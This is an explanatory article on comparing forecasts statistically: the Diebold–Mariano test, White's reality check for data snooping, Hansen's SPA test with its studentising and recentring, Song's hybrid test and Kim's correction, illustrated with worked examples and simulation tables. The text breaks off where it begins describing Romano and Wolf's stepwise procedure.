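# Model confidence sets and tests of superior predictive ability: how they compare forecasts, and why the test statistic can change the result

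## Comparing two forecasts, and the trouble with comparing many (1995 to 2000)

Forecast comparison is the part of statistics and econometrics concerned with judging which of several forecasting methods is most accurate, using their records on the same data. Economists compare forecasts of inflation and output growth, and banks compare forecasts of their trading losses. The records are short and noisy, so a method may have the lowest average error only by luck, and the effect of luck on the lowest average error tends to grow with the number of methods a researcher tries.

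Econometricians have two well-known procedures for comparing many forecasts. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, from 2005, takes one forecast as a benchmark and tests whether any rival is more accurate. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, needs no benchmark. It removes models one at a time until a test no longer finds a significant difference in accuracy among those that remain. The two procedures can give different answers on the same forecasts, largely because they turn differences in accuracy into test statistics in different ways. Both build on a test for comparing two forecasts, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

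### Forecasts, outcomes and losses

A model that fits past data closely may still forecast badly, so researchers usually score models on data not used to fit them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 days of stock returns. She estimates a model's parameters on the first 750 days (the estimation window), forecasts the return on day 751, and records how far the forecast was from the actual return. She then does the same for each remaining day, which gives her 250 out-of-sample forecasts with their outcomes.

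Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, define three ways she can treat the estimation window. Under the fixed scheme, she estimates the parameters once, on days 1 to 750, and uses them for all 250 forecasts. Under the rolling scheme, she re-estimates them every day on the latest 750 days, so the forecast for day 752 uses days 2 to 751. Under the recursive scheme, she re-estimates them every day on all the data so far, so the last forecast uses 999 days. Rolling windows suit changing conditions because they drop old data. She also has to choose where to split the sample. More evaluation days give more information about accuracy, while more estimation days give better parameters and probably better forecasts. Clark and McCracken found little in the literature on the best compromise.

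A loss is a score for one forecast at one date, and lower is better. If the forecast is 2 and the outcome is 5, the error is 3, the squared-error loss is 9 and the absolute-error loss is 3. Some losses differ for errors of the same size in opposite directions. The linex loss, exp(u) − u − 1 for an error u in its simplest form, is about 16.1 when the outcome is 3 above the forecast and about 2.0 when it is 3 below.

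The loss differential d is model 1's loss minus model 2's loss on the same date, so it is positive when model 2 did better. The average of d over the 250 days ranks the two models in the sample, and one nearly always comes out ahead, even when the two are equally good. But the researcher wants to know which model has the lower expected loss, meaning the average its losses would approach over an endless run of such dates.

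Clark and McCracken distinguish two meanings of expected loss. One is the loss a model would have if its parameters were known exactly. The other is the loss of the forecasts a researcher can actually make, with parameters estimated from a limited window. Adding a predictor with a real but small effect can reduce the first loss and increase the second, because the error in its estimated coefficient adds noise to every forecast. Under the first meaning, parameter estimation generally changes the variance of the average loss, and Kenneth West derived the correction in 1996. The correction vanishes when the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample. It also vanishes when the researcher both fits and scores by squared error, provided neither model is a special case of the other.

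### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, the first version of their paper, proposed a test of the null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate, meaning that the expected difference between their losses is zero. Unlike earlier tests, which needed well-behaved errors, it allowed almost any loss function, symmetric or not, and forecast errors that were biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute its quick success with applied forecasters to this generality and to its simplicity, since it amounts to a robust t-statistic.

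With n dates, the statistic is

DM = √n × (average of d) / σ̂,

where σ̂ estimates the long-run standard deviation of d. The long-run variance is

σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

in which γ₀ is the ordinary variance of d and γⱼ is the covariance between values of d that lie j dates apart. If the differentials are independent over time, only γ₀ remains. If good and bad spells persist, the covariances are positive, σ² is larger, and the statistic moves towards zero. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation as the typical finding in empirical macroeconomics.

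With an average differential of 0.3, a long-run standard deviation of 2.4 and 250 dates, the standard error is 2.4/√250, or about 0.152, and the statistic is 0.3/0.152, or about 1.98. Under the null of equal accuracy, the statistic is approximately standard normal in long samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 occurs about 5% of the time, and the researcher narrowly rejects the null at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the expected differential runs from about 0.002 to 0.6. If the differentials follow a first-order autoregressive process with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring dates, their ordinary standard deviation is only about 1.76, and a researcher who ignored the autocorrelation would report a t-statistic of 2.69.

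The test depends heavily on σ̂, and estimating it is the test's weak point. For forecasts h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano's original rule adds up the covariances to lag h − 1, because the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are uncorrelated beyond that lag. But real forecasts are seldom optimal. The sum can also be negative, in which case the statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently for multi-step forecasts at the sample sizes researchers use. Weights that decline with the lag (the Bartlett kernel) prevent negative values, but the estimate is still noisy.

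In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. With 75 dates and forecasts 12 steps ahead, the original test at a nominal 5% rejected 16.0% of the time. A "fixed-b" version, which spreads the Bartlett weights over many more lags and raises the critical value to allow for the extra noise, rejected 5.2% of the time. They also compared a survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast of US output growth over 40 quarters. The original statistic was 2.79, which led to rejection. The fixed-b statistic was 2.26, which did not, because the critical value for 40 dates is about 2.64. The same formula gives about 2.21 for 250 dates, so the 1.98 above would not be significant either if the 2.4 came from a fixed-b estimate.

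The normal approximation can also fail in longer samples if only a few dates carry the information. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, studied forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 2.5% of days. On ordinary days the difference between two such forecasts' scores is known in advance and favours the less conservative one. Only exceedances can reverse this, and a 250-day window has about six. With so few, σ̂ tends to be too small, and the test tends to favour the less conservative forecast whichever is better. In 250-day windows for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less conservative model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more conservative one. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls rejecting equality in the wrong direction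 a type III error.

### Twenty rivals and one benchmark

All of this applies to a single pair of forecasts chosen before anyone looked at the results, which is rarely how researchers work. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the usual practice to an old newsletter fraud. The swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, and repeats this each week. If he starts with 10,240 names, after ten weeks ten people will have received only correct predictions. White defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose or test models. With a time series this is often unavoidable, because there is only one sample of the past.

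Suppose a benchmark, meaning a forecast chosen before looking at the results, has 20 rivals, each with exactly the same expected loss as the benchmark. If each rival is tested at the 5% level for being better, each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, which makes the rival look significantly better when it is not. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five rivals it is 23%, and with a hundred it is 99.4%. This probability is called the familywise error rate, and a researcher has to control it if she means to pick out the best-looking rival and use it.

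The loss differentials are not independent, because each contains the same benchmark's loss. A run of bad luck for the benchmark therefore makes all 20 rivals look better at once. If the 21 models' losses are independent of each other and equally variable, any two differentials have a correlation of 0.5, and the familywise error rate is about 34% by the normal approximation. If the 20 rivals are near-copies of one model, the rate is close to 5%.

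The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the 20 rivals at 0.05/20, or 0.25%. It keeps the familywise rate at or below 5% whatever the dependence among the tests. But it raises the one-sided critical value from 1.645 to 2.81, and when the rivals are near-copies of one another, the familywise rate falls to around 0.25%, which removes most of the chance of finding a better model.

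White's own illustration had 3,654 rivals, each a regression that forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 using a different combination of three out of 29 technical indicators of the kind commodity traders watch. He compared their forecasts over 758 days from 1991 to 1994 with those of a benchmark containing only a constant. Taken alone, the best regression had a p-value of 0.107 against the benchmark, but after allowing for the search, White put it at 0.367. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.107 by 3,654, which gives an uninformative bound of 1. To do better, White had to estimate how the 3,654 average differentials vary together.

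### Resampling blocks of dates

For this he used the bootstrap, which estimates how a statistic varies by recomputing it on artificial samples drawn from the real one. The ordinary bootstrap draws single dates at random with replacement, which suits only data without serial correlation, as the lecture slides *Technical Trading* (2014) point out. Drawing single dates breaks up the runs of good and bad luck, and in the worked example it would again give a standard deviation of 1.76 instead of 2.4. A block bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive dates, which keeps the dependence within each block.

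White used a version with blocks of random length, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano had introduced in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). The random lengths make the artificial series stationary, like the original. It goes like this:

1. Draw a first date at random from the n evaluation dates.
2. With a small probability q, draw the next date afresh at random. Otherwise take the date that follows the last one, going back to date 1 after date n. Blocks then have an average length of 1/q.
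3. Continue until there are n dates. With n = 10, the draw might be 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, in which dates 5 and 6 appear twice and dates 3 and 8 not at all.
4. Average each rival's loss differential over the drawn dates, and subtract the rival's average in the real sample. What remains is an example of pure sampling error.
5. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times.

With one rival model, the spread of these errors gives another estimate of the long-run standard deviation. With many rivals, the researcher takes the largest error in each repetition. The distribution of these maxima shows how good the best rival tends to look when none is better than the benchmark.

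Step 4 must use the same drawn dates for every model. A turbulent day is bad for all the forecasts at once, and keeping each date's losses together preserves the correlations between models, so they don't have to be estimated. If 20 rivals are identical, shared dates give them equal errors in every repetition, and the 5% critical value for the largest t-statistic is 1.645, the correct value for a single rival. If the dates were drawn separately for each rival, the bootstrap would treat the 20 as independent and give a critical value of 2.80. White drew the dates once, at the start, and reused them for every model, so a second researcher with the same random seed can add models to the search later without the first researcher's full table of losses.

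The bootstrap still requires a choice of block length. S. N. Lahiri showed in 1999 that when the bootstrap estimates the long-run variance, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/b and the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to b/n, where b is the average block length and n is the number of dates. Balancing the two gives a best length proportional to the cube root of n, with a constant that depends on the autocorrelation. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, gave a way to estimate that constant from the data. For the differentials in the worked example, with 250 dates and a correlation of 0.3, the formula in the slides gives blocks of about five dates. The constants have since had to be corrected. Nordman (2009), in *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance*, proved that the variance of the estimate with random block lengths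 matches that of a bootstrap with fixed, non-overlapping blocks, whereas Politis and White had believed that random lengths made the estimate much more variable.

### Equality or inequality

With many rivals, "no better than the benchmark" and "as good as the benchmark" become different hypotheses. Under a null of equality, all the expected losses are the same. Under a null of inequalities, no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, but any of them may have a higher one. Suppose the benchmark's expected loss is 1.0 and two rivals have expected losses of 1.0 and 1.5. The equality null is false, and a good test will reject it given enough data, but only because the second rival is worse, which is no reason to abandon the benchmark. The inequality null is true. If the first rival's expected loss were 0.9 instead, both nulls would be false.

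West's 1996 theory leads to a test of whether the models perform equally well. The test combines all the average differentials into one chi-squared statistic, so a rival far worse than the benchmark counts as evidence against equality just as a far better one does. White wanted to know whether the best model found in a search was worth using, so he chose the inequality null, that no rival beats the benchmark, and his reality check uses the largest average differential as its statistic. The model confidence set has no benchmark and tests equality among the models not yet eliminated.

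The inequality null is harder to test than an equality null. Equality fixes every expected differential at zero, so once the researcher has estimated the variances and correlations, they know what sampling error alone would produce. The inequality null covers infinitely many cases, from every rival tying with the benchmark to every rival being far worse, and the distribution of the largest average differential differs among them. White computed his p-values for the case in which every rival ties.

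## Testing a benchmark against many rivals: the reality check and Hansen's test (2000 to 2005)

### White's statistic

White's reality check (RC) starts from each rival's average loss differential, taken as the benchmark's loss minus the rival's. With n evaluation dates, and d̄ₖ for the average differential of rival k, the statistic is

T_RC = max over k of √n × d̄ₖ.

The reality check statistic always comes from the rival with the lowest average loss. The factor √n keeps the sampling error about the same size at any sample length, whereas a rival that is truly better than the benchmark raises the statistic in proportion to √n.

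White compares it with the largest sampling error in each bootstrap sample:

T*_RC = max over k of √n × (d̄*ₖ − d̄ₖ),

where d̄*ₖ is rival k's average over the resampled dates. The p-value is the share of bootstrap samples in which T*_RC is larger than T_RC. If that happens in 50 samples out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.05.

Subtracting d̄ₖ centres every rival on zero, as if all of them tied with the benchmark. White chose this case because it makes a large maximum more likely than any other case in which the null is true. Making a tied rival worse can't raise the largest average differential. So a critical value that limits false rejections to 5% when every rival ties also keeps them at or below 5% in every other case where the null is true. Statisticians call the case where every rival ties the least favourable configuration, meaning the true null that is hardest to tell from a false one.

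In his S&P 500 study, White scored the 3,654 regressions a second time, on whether they predicted the direction of the market. The best one was right on 415 of the 758 days, compared with 385 for the benchmark. Tested alone, that regression had a p-value of 0.0036. The reality check gave 0.204, so a search through 3,654 regressions with no advantage would produce a lead at least this large about one time in five.

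White also tracked the p-value as his search added regressions. It dropped whenever a new best regression appeared. Otherwise it rose slowly or, for some stretches, not at all, because the regressions' forecasts were highly correlated. He concluded that searching through many models need not raise the p-value much. He also proved that, for a fixed number of rivals, the probability that the test detects a truly better rival approaches 1 as the evaluation sample grows.

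The method takes little computation. Under roughly the conditions in which West's correction for parameter estimation vanishes, the researcher can resample the losses without re-estimating the forecasting models on each bootstrap sample. White also described a version that estimates the covariance matrix of the differentials and draws random numbers from a normal distribution with that matrix. With 3,654 rivals, the matrix has 6.7 million distinct entries to estimate from 758 dates. The lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014) report that in practice researchers use only the bootstrap version.

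### How poor alternatives weaken the reality check

The least favourable configuration assumes that every rival performs exactly as well as the benchmark, which is seldom true in a real search. Some rivals are much worse, and including them can greatly reduce the test's power.

Suppose a rival's scaled average differential, √n × d̄, has an expected value of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If it is the only rival, the 5% critical value is 1.645 and the reality check has a power (the probability of rejecting a false null) of 91%. Now suppose the researcher adds a much worse rival, with an expected value of −50 and a standard deviation of 10. The worse rival practically never has the larger differential in the real data, so T_RC is practically unchanged. But the bootstrap centres the worse rival on zero, and with a standard deviation of 10 it produces nearly all the large maxima. This raises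 the critical value to 16.45, which the good rival has practically no chance of reaching, so the power falls to practically zero.

Rivals like this are common. A model that makes wild forecasts tends to have losses that are high on average and vary widely, and a researcher who generates models automatically will probably produce many such models. This still matters to people who screen trading strategies, since *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) lists the reality check and Hansen's test among the mature tools for correcting for data snooping.

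Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, traced the weakness to two features of the reality check. It relies on the least favourable configuration, and it compares rivals' average differentials without standardising them. He illustrated the first problem with a much simpler test. A researcher wants to test whether a population mean is zero, using √n times the sample mean as her statistic, but does not know the standard deviation. She could compute the critical value from the largest standard deviation she thinks possible. If the true standard deviation is 1 and her upper limit is 10, her critical value is 19.6 instead of 1.96, so she will hardly ever reject the null, even when it is false. She would do better to use the data to rule out standard deviations that are clearly too large.

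The rivals' expected losses are unknown, but the data contain information about them. If a rival has done very badly over hundreds of dates, there is little reason to allow for the possibility that it ties with the benchmark. Hansen showed that, as the number of rivals increases, a test based on the least favourable configuration performs worse and worse relative to one that uses this information, and he advised against using the reality check in its original form.

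Simulations that White ran with Ryan Sullivan suggested that the reality check usually rejected the null hypothesis too rarely, and that its critical values were more accurate when the differentials had fewer extreme values. White named recentring and rescaling as possible improvements but left them for later work. Hansen made both changes in his 2005 article, *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability*, to produce the SPA test.

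### Studentising

To studentise an average is to divide it by its estimated standard error. Hansen's statistic is

T_SPA = max [ max over k of √n × d̄ₖ / ω̂ₖ , 0 ],

where ω̂ₖ estimates the standard deviation of √n × d̄ₖ. This is the long-run standard deviation from the Diebold–Mariano test, so each term inside the inner maximum is the Diebold–Mariano statistic for one rival against the benchmark. The SPA statistic is the largest of these, or zero if the benchmark has the lowest average loss of all. In that event there is no evidence against the benchmark and no reason to reject. The floor of zero also solves a technical problem, since without it the statistic would head for minus infinity in long samples whenever every rival was worse than the benchmark.

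Hansen's formula for ω̂ₖ matches the random-length blocks of the bootstrap:

ω̂ₖ² = γ₀ + 2 × (κ₁γ₁ + κ₂γ₂ + …), with κᵢ = ((n − i)/n)(1 − q)ⁱ + (i/n)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

Here γᵢ is the covariance between rival k's differentials i dates apart, and q is the probability of starting a new block. The weights κᵢ shrink as the lag i grows, and faster when blocks are short. A researcher can also compute the standard deviation directly from the bootstrap averages.

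Hansen argued for studentising mainly because it usually raises the power. He gave an example with two rivals, which *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* reproduces. The two scaled average differentials are independent. The first rival ties with the benchmark and has a standard deviation of 2, while the second is better than the benchmark, with an expected value of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Without studentising, the noisy first rival determines the critical value, which is about 3.30. The better rival exceeds this about one time in ten, and the power is about 15% when we include the times the noisy rival exceeds it by luck. With studentising, both rivals have a standard deviation of 1, the critical value falls to 1.95, and the power rises to about 53%.

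Studentising does not always help, however. Suppose the noisy rival is the better one, with an expected value of 4, and the other ties with the benchmark. The noisy rival's t-statistic is then centred on 2, as the better rival's was before, and the power of the studentised test is again 53%. Without studentising, the power is about 64%, because the quiet rival has almost no effect on the critical value of 3.30, and nearly all of the test's 5% rejection probability under the null comes from the noisy rival. Hansen gave another exception, in which all the rivals' differentials are equally variable. Dividing them all by the same number would change nothing, but each ω̂ₖ is an estimate, and its error carries over into the statistic. He thought such exceptions were unlikely to matter much in empirical work. That seems reasonable when the very variable rivals are mostly bad ones, as they tend to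 be in an automated search, but it is less obvious when the rivals are a few carefully built models and the most ambitious of them is also the most erratic.

### Recentring

Studentising solves only part of the problem in the earlier example with the hopeless rival. It lowers the critical value from 16.45 to 1.95 and raises the power from zero to 85%. Power is still six points lower than it would be without that rival, because the bootstrap is still run as if the rival might be as good as the benchmark.

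Hansen's remedy is to let the data decide where to centre each rival. If rival k has

√n × d̄ₖ / ω̂ₖ ≤ −√(2 log log n),

its bootstrap values keep their centre at d̄ₖ, the poor average it had in the sample. Every other rival gets a centre of zero, as in the reality check. The logarithms are natural ones. With 160 dates, log n is 5.08, its logarithm is 1.62, and the threshold is −√3.25, or −1.80. The threshold hardly moves with the length of the sample: it is −1.97 at 1,000 dates and −2.29 at a million. In the example the hopeless rival has a t-statistic of about −5, far below the threshold, so it almost never produces the largest bootstrap value. The critical value returns to 1.645 and the power to 91%.

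The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its expected value as the sample grows. If a rival exactly ties with the benchmark, its t-statistic fluctuates, in the limit, as far as this boundary but no farther, so the rule eventually centres it on zero, which is correct. If the rival is worse, its t-statistic falls in proportion to √n and eventually stays below the boundary.

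In samples of ordinary length, the rule makes mistakes in both directions. With 160 dates, a rival that is as good as the benchmark has a 3.6% chance of a t-statistic below −1.80. A mildly worse rival, with an expected t-statistic of −1, has only a 21% chance of falling below that threshold, and otherwise it still raises the critical value. Hansen meant the rule to be cautious because a rival slightly worse than the benchmark can still rank first by luck. Removing every rival with a negative average differential would make the test reject too often. He complained that others had misquoted an earlier version of the article as "discarding the poor models", when his test keeps all of them and reduces the influence of some.

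Other thresholds are just as valid in theory. The earlier version of the article used −¼ × n^(1/4), which is −0.89 at 160 dates and would class many more rivals as poor. Because the choice affects the p-value, Hansen proposed reporting the p-value from his own rule, which he called consistent, along with a lower and an upper p-value that bound what any such threshold can give. All three use the same statistic and differ only in the centres. Suppose there are 160 dates and three independent rivals, A, B and C, with t-statistics of 2.0, −0.7 and −3.0. The table gives the centre of each rival's bootstrap t-statistics and the resulting p-value under the normal approximation.

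| p-value | Centre of A (t = 2.0) | Centre of B (t = −0.7) | Centre of C (t = −3.0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Consistent | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.045 |
| Lower | 0 | −0.7 | −3.0 | 0.026 |

The upper p-value is that of a studentised reality check, with every rival centred on zero, and is safe but often too large. The lower p-value centres each rival with a negative average on that average instead, and is generally too small. If two independent rivals both tie with the benchmark, a test based on the lower p-value at 5% rejects about 6.5% of the time, because a rival that was unlucky in the sample no longer counts as a full competitor. Hansen proved that the consistent p-value converges to the correct one as the sample grows. A wide gap between the upper and lower values suggests that the comparison contains poor alternatives.

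In full, the SPA test goes as follows:

1. Compute d̄ₖ and ω̂ₖ for each rival, and from them T_SPA.
2. Choose each rival's centre mₖ. It is 0 for the upper p-value. For the consistent one it is d̄ₖ if the t-statistic is at or below −√(2 log log n), and 0 otherwise. For the lower one it is d̄ₖ if that is negative, and 0 otherwise.
3. Draw n dates with the stationary bootstrap, using the same dates for every rival, and compute each rival's average differential d̄*ₖ over them.
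4. Compute √n × (d̄*ₖ − d̄ₖ + mₖ) / ω̂ₖ for each rival, with the ω̂ₖ of step 1. Record the largest, or zero if they are all negative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Hansen's advice was to increase the number of repetitions until the results stopped changing.
6. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded value is larger than T_SPA. If T_SPA is zero, do not reject.

One set of draws is enough to compute all three p-values. *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* counts six possible p-values, since a researcher can combine each of the three sets of centres with a studentised or a plain statistic. White's reality check uses the plain statistic with the upper centres. According to the slides, studentising matters most in practice, while recentring becomes important in large collections of automatically generated rules, some of which may be very poor.

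A rejection shows that at least one rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. Identifying any others that also beat the benchmark requires the stepwise tests developed soon afterwards.

### Simulations with 100 rivals

Hansen tested both procedures on artificial losses, for which he knew the right answer. One set of experiments had 200 dates and 100 rivals. He drew every model's losses independently from normal distributions and controlled the expected losses with two numbers. The first, Λ₁, is the first rival's expected loss relative to the benchmark, multiplied by √n, so a negative value makes that rival better. The other 99 rivals are no better than the benchmark, and their expected relative losses, scaled the same way, are spread evenly from just above zero to the second number, Λ₀. Worse models also have more variable losses, as they usually do in practice.

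With Λ₀ = 10 and Λ₁ = −3, one rival is clearly better than the benchmark and most of the others are clearly worse. At the 5% level, the SPA test rejected 84.3% of the time. The reality check rejected 0.6% of the time, less often than a test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time.

This setting is extreme, but the reality check also does badly in milder ones. In *Testing Predictive Ability and Power Robustification*, Song (2012) ran the same design with smaller values of Λ₀. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level when one rival was better by the same amount as before (Λ₁ = −3).

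| Λ₀ (spread of the 99 other rivals) | Simulation | Reality check | SPA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all tie with the benchmark) | Song | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| 2 | Song | 6.2% | 70.4% |
| 4 | Song | 1.9% | 72.2% |
| 10 | Hansen | 0.6% | 84.3% |

Of Hansen's two changes, studentising must account for nearly all the difference between 6.2% and 70.4% in the row with Λ₀ = 2. Recentring seldom has an effect there, because even the worst rival has an expected t-statistic of only about −1.4 and the threshold at 200 dates is −1.83. Studentising matters because the better rival's losses are the least variable in the group, and the unstudentised maximum puts it at a disadvantage against 99 noisier rivals. Recentring matters more in the lower rows. About a third of the poor rivals have expected t-statistics below the threshold when Λ₀ is 4, and nearly three quarters do when it is 10, which probably explains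 why the SPA test's power is highest in the last row.

In Song's simulations, the SPA test rejected a true null more often than the reality check did. When all 100 rivals tied with the benchmark, the SPA test rejected 7.1% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the reality check. When the other rivals were worse than the benchmark and none was better, both tests rejected less than 5% of the time. At Λ₀ = 4, the SPA test rejected 1.2% of the time and the reality check never did in 2,000 runs.

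### Forecasts of US inflation

Hansen also applied the two tests to forecasts of US inflation over 160 quarters, scoring them by absolute error. His benchmark was a random walk, a simple rule that is often hard to beat. It forecasts that inflation will stay at its latest value.

He ran the comparison with a small group of 352 rivals and again with all 3,656.

| Rivals | Reality check p-value | SPA test p-value |
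|---|---|---|
| 352 | 0.106 | 0.048 |
| 3,656 | 0.963 | 0.100 |

With the small group, a researcher working at the 5% level would keep the random walk if she used the reality check and reject it if she used the SPA test. With all the rivals, the reality check would have led her to think that there was no evidence against the random walk. Yet adding rivals can't reduce the largest average differential, and the evidence in favour of the original 352 was the same as before. The change was in the distribution with which White's method compares that differential. A p-value of 0.963 means that when the bootstrap made every rival tie with the benchmark, the best of them nearly always looked better than the best one in the real data. If all 3,656 really had tied, a p-value that high would have turned up less than 4% of the time. This suggests that many of the rivals were poor and that the least favourable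 configuration described them badly.

The SPA test's p-value also rose, from 0.048 to 0.100. Part of the rise is a proper adjustment for a wider search, since some of the extra rivals may have been about as good as the benchmark and had a fair chance of looking better by luck. Part may come from mildly poor rivals that the threshold did not filter out. The researcher's choice of rivals therefore still affects the result, and she could move the p-value across 5% by adding models that nobody would use.

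The two statistics also came from different models. White's came from the regression with the lowest average absolute error, 0.0082, which had a t-statistic of 2.75 against the random walk. Hansen's came from a regression with a higher error, 0.0096, but a larger t-statistic, 2.94. The first regression had the larger advantage, but its differentials must have been so much more variable that the advantage was less certain. A rejection by the SPA test therefore rests on the model with the strongest evidence of being better than the benchmark, and does not necessarily support the model with the lowest loss. Much of the disagreement among versions of the model confidence set also arises because the model with the lowest loss may not have the largest t-statistic.

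A t-statistic of 2.94 for a single rival chosen in advance would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.0016. The SPA test's p-value, which allows for the search over many rivals, is at least thirty times as large.

### Song's objection and the hybrid test

Hansen's changes made the test far more powerful in settings like these, but it can still be biased, meaning that it rejects some false nulls less often than some true ones. Hansen had shown that the reality check has this defect. Song proved it for a family of tests that compare the largest one-sided difference with a fixed critical value, and he argued that Hansen's recentring only partly fixes it. The problem is worst when a single rival is slightly better than the benchmark and the rest are worse, but not by enough for Hansen's threshold to screen them out.

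Suppose there are 200 dates and 100 independent rivals. One rival is better than the benchmark, with an expected t-statistic of 1, and the other 99 are worse, with expected t-statistics of −1.5. About 37% of the 99 will have t-statistics below the threshold of −1.83. The SPA test then sets its critical value at about 3.15, based on the 63 or so rivals that remain, and the better rival's t-statistic exceeds that only 1.6% of the time. If all 100 had tied with the benchmark, the test would have rejected about 5% of the time, so the benchmark is more likely to survive in this example even though one rival is better.

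A test can be required to reject exactly 5% of the time in every case where no rival is better than the benchmark and at least one ties with it. In his 2003 paper, Hansen treated a condition of this kind as necessary for an unbiased test. Song cites a later result by the econometrician Donald Andrews that tests with this property have poor power under general conditions, so Song tried to reduce the bias without removing it entirely.

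He did so by adding a statistic that Oliver Linton, Esfandiar Maasoumi and Yoon-Jae Whang had used for a different problem, the comparison of whole distributions. With tₖ for the t-statistic of rival k, it is

T_S = min [ max over k of tₖ , max over k of (−tₖ) ].

This statistic is large only if at least one rival looks much better than the benchmark and at least one other looks much worse. Both rarely happen at once when every rival ties with the benchmark, so the critical value is low. With two independent rivals that both tie, the statistic exceeds 1.22 only 2.5% of the time, because one t-statistic has to be above 1.22 and the other below −1.22. When many rivals really are worse, at least one is likely to look much worse, so a rival that looks moderately better is enough for a rejection.

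Song's hybrid test rejects if either T_S or the SPA statistic exceeds its critical value. T_S should exceed its critical value 2.5% of the time when all rivals tie with the benchmark, and the SPA critical value is chosen to bring the total rejection rate to 5%. In his simulations with 100 rivals, Λ₀ = 4 and Λ₁ = −3, the hybrid test rejected 78.8% of the time, against 72.2% for the SPA test. When the other 99 rivals tied with the benchmark instead, it rejected 67.6% of the time, against 70.8%. In other simulations, the hybrid test did better than the SPA test when 20 of the 100 rivals beat the benchmark, but slightly worse when 80 did.

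These gains may not all be real. Kim (2020), in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability*, showed that the hybrid test can reject a true null far too often. Two independent rivals are enough to show this, one that ties with the benchmark and one that is much worse. The much worse rival makes max(−tₖ) very large, so T_S is simply the t-statistic of the rival that ties. That statistic exceeds the critical value of 1.22 about 11.2% of the time, more than twice the intended 5% rejection rate. The problem is that Song's test uses the case in which every rival ties. That case is the least favourable for the largest t-statistic, which makes the reality check safe, but it is not the least favourable for T_S.

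Kim simulated 200 dates and 50 rivals, of which 45 tied with the benchmark and five were clearly worse. The hybrid test rejected the null 14.9% of the time at the 5% level and 7.0% at the 1% level. Song's simulations had not shown this problem because, whenever the null was true in them, either all the rivals tied or almost all were worse. The over-rejection is most severe when most rivals tie and a few are worse. At the 5% level, it disappears when fewer than about 30% of the rivals tie.

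Kim's correction uses Hansen's idea. It moves the bootstrap centre of any rival whose t-statistic is below −√(log n), which is −2.30 at 200 dates, so that clearly poor rivals are no longer treated as equals. Kim proved that, for any given set of expected losses, the corrected test rejects a true null at most 5% of the time in the limit. However, the sample size at which the limit becomes a good guide can depend on the expected losses, which are unknown. Kim notes that White's and Hansen's theories also deal only with this weaker kind of guarantee. The corrected hybrid test does not satisfy the stronger kind, which would hold for all sets of expected losses at once at a given sample size.

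Song's main application repeated White's study on newer data. He used the same 3,654 regressions to forecast daily S&P 500 returns on 187 days from October 2007 to July 1, 2008, and compared them with a benchmark based on the average past return. With an average block length of ten days, the p-value was 0.191 for the reality check, 0.160 for the SPA test and 0.067 for the hybrid test, so only the hybrid test rejected at the 10% level. Tested on its own, the best regression had a p-value of 0.009.

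None of the 3,654 t-statistics was below Hansen's threshold, which is −1.82 for 187 days, so recentring had no effect, and the small difference between the reality check and the SPA test came entirely from studentising. The absence of t-statistics below the threshold also means that there were no clearly poor rivals of the kind that cause the over-rejection in Kim's examples. Her result is a reason to be careful with the hybrid p-value of 0.067, though it doesn't show that the value is wrong. Another reason is that the p-value depends on block length. It was 0.098 with blocks of four days on average and 0.125 with the two-day blocks that White had used. With the two-day blocks, none of the three tests rejected at the 10% level.

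## Finding which models beat the benchmark: stepwise tests (2005 to 2010)

### From one p-value to a list of models

The SPA test gives one p-value for the whole group of rivals, but a researcher who also computes the 5% critical value can identify every rival whose t-statistic exceeds it as better than the benchmark. The risk of wrongly identifying even one rival is still about 5%. Rivals below the critical value remain undecided, and some may fall just short of it.

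Suppose a benchmark has ten rivals with independent t-statistics. The five largest are 4.1, 3.3, 2.9, 2.5 and 2.2, and the others are below 1.6. Under the normal approximation, the critical value for ten rivals is 2.57, so the first step finds that three beat the benchmark. If those three findings are correct, only the other seven rivals can still produce a false rejection. The critical value for seven is 2.44, which the rival at 2.5 exceeds. The critical value for the remaining six is 2.39, which the rival at 2.2 does not exceed, so the procedure stops with a list of four.

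This is the stepwise method that Romano and Wolf (2005) proposed in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*. They replaced the single null hypothesis of the reality check with a separate one for each rival, that this rival is no better than the benchmark, and set out to reject as many false ones as possible. The studentised version goes like this:

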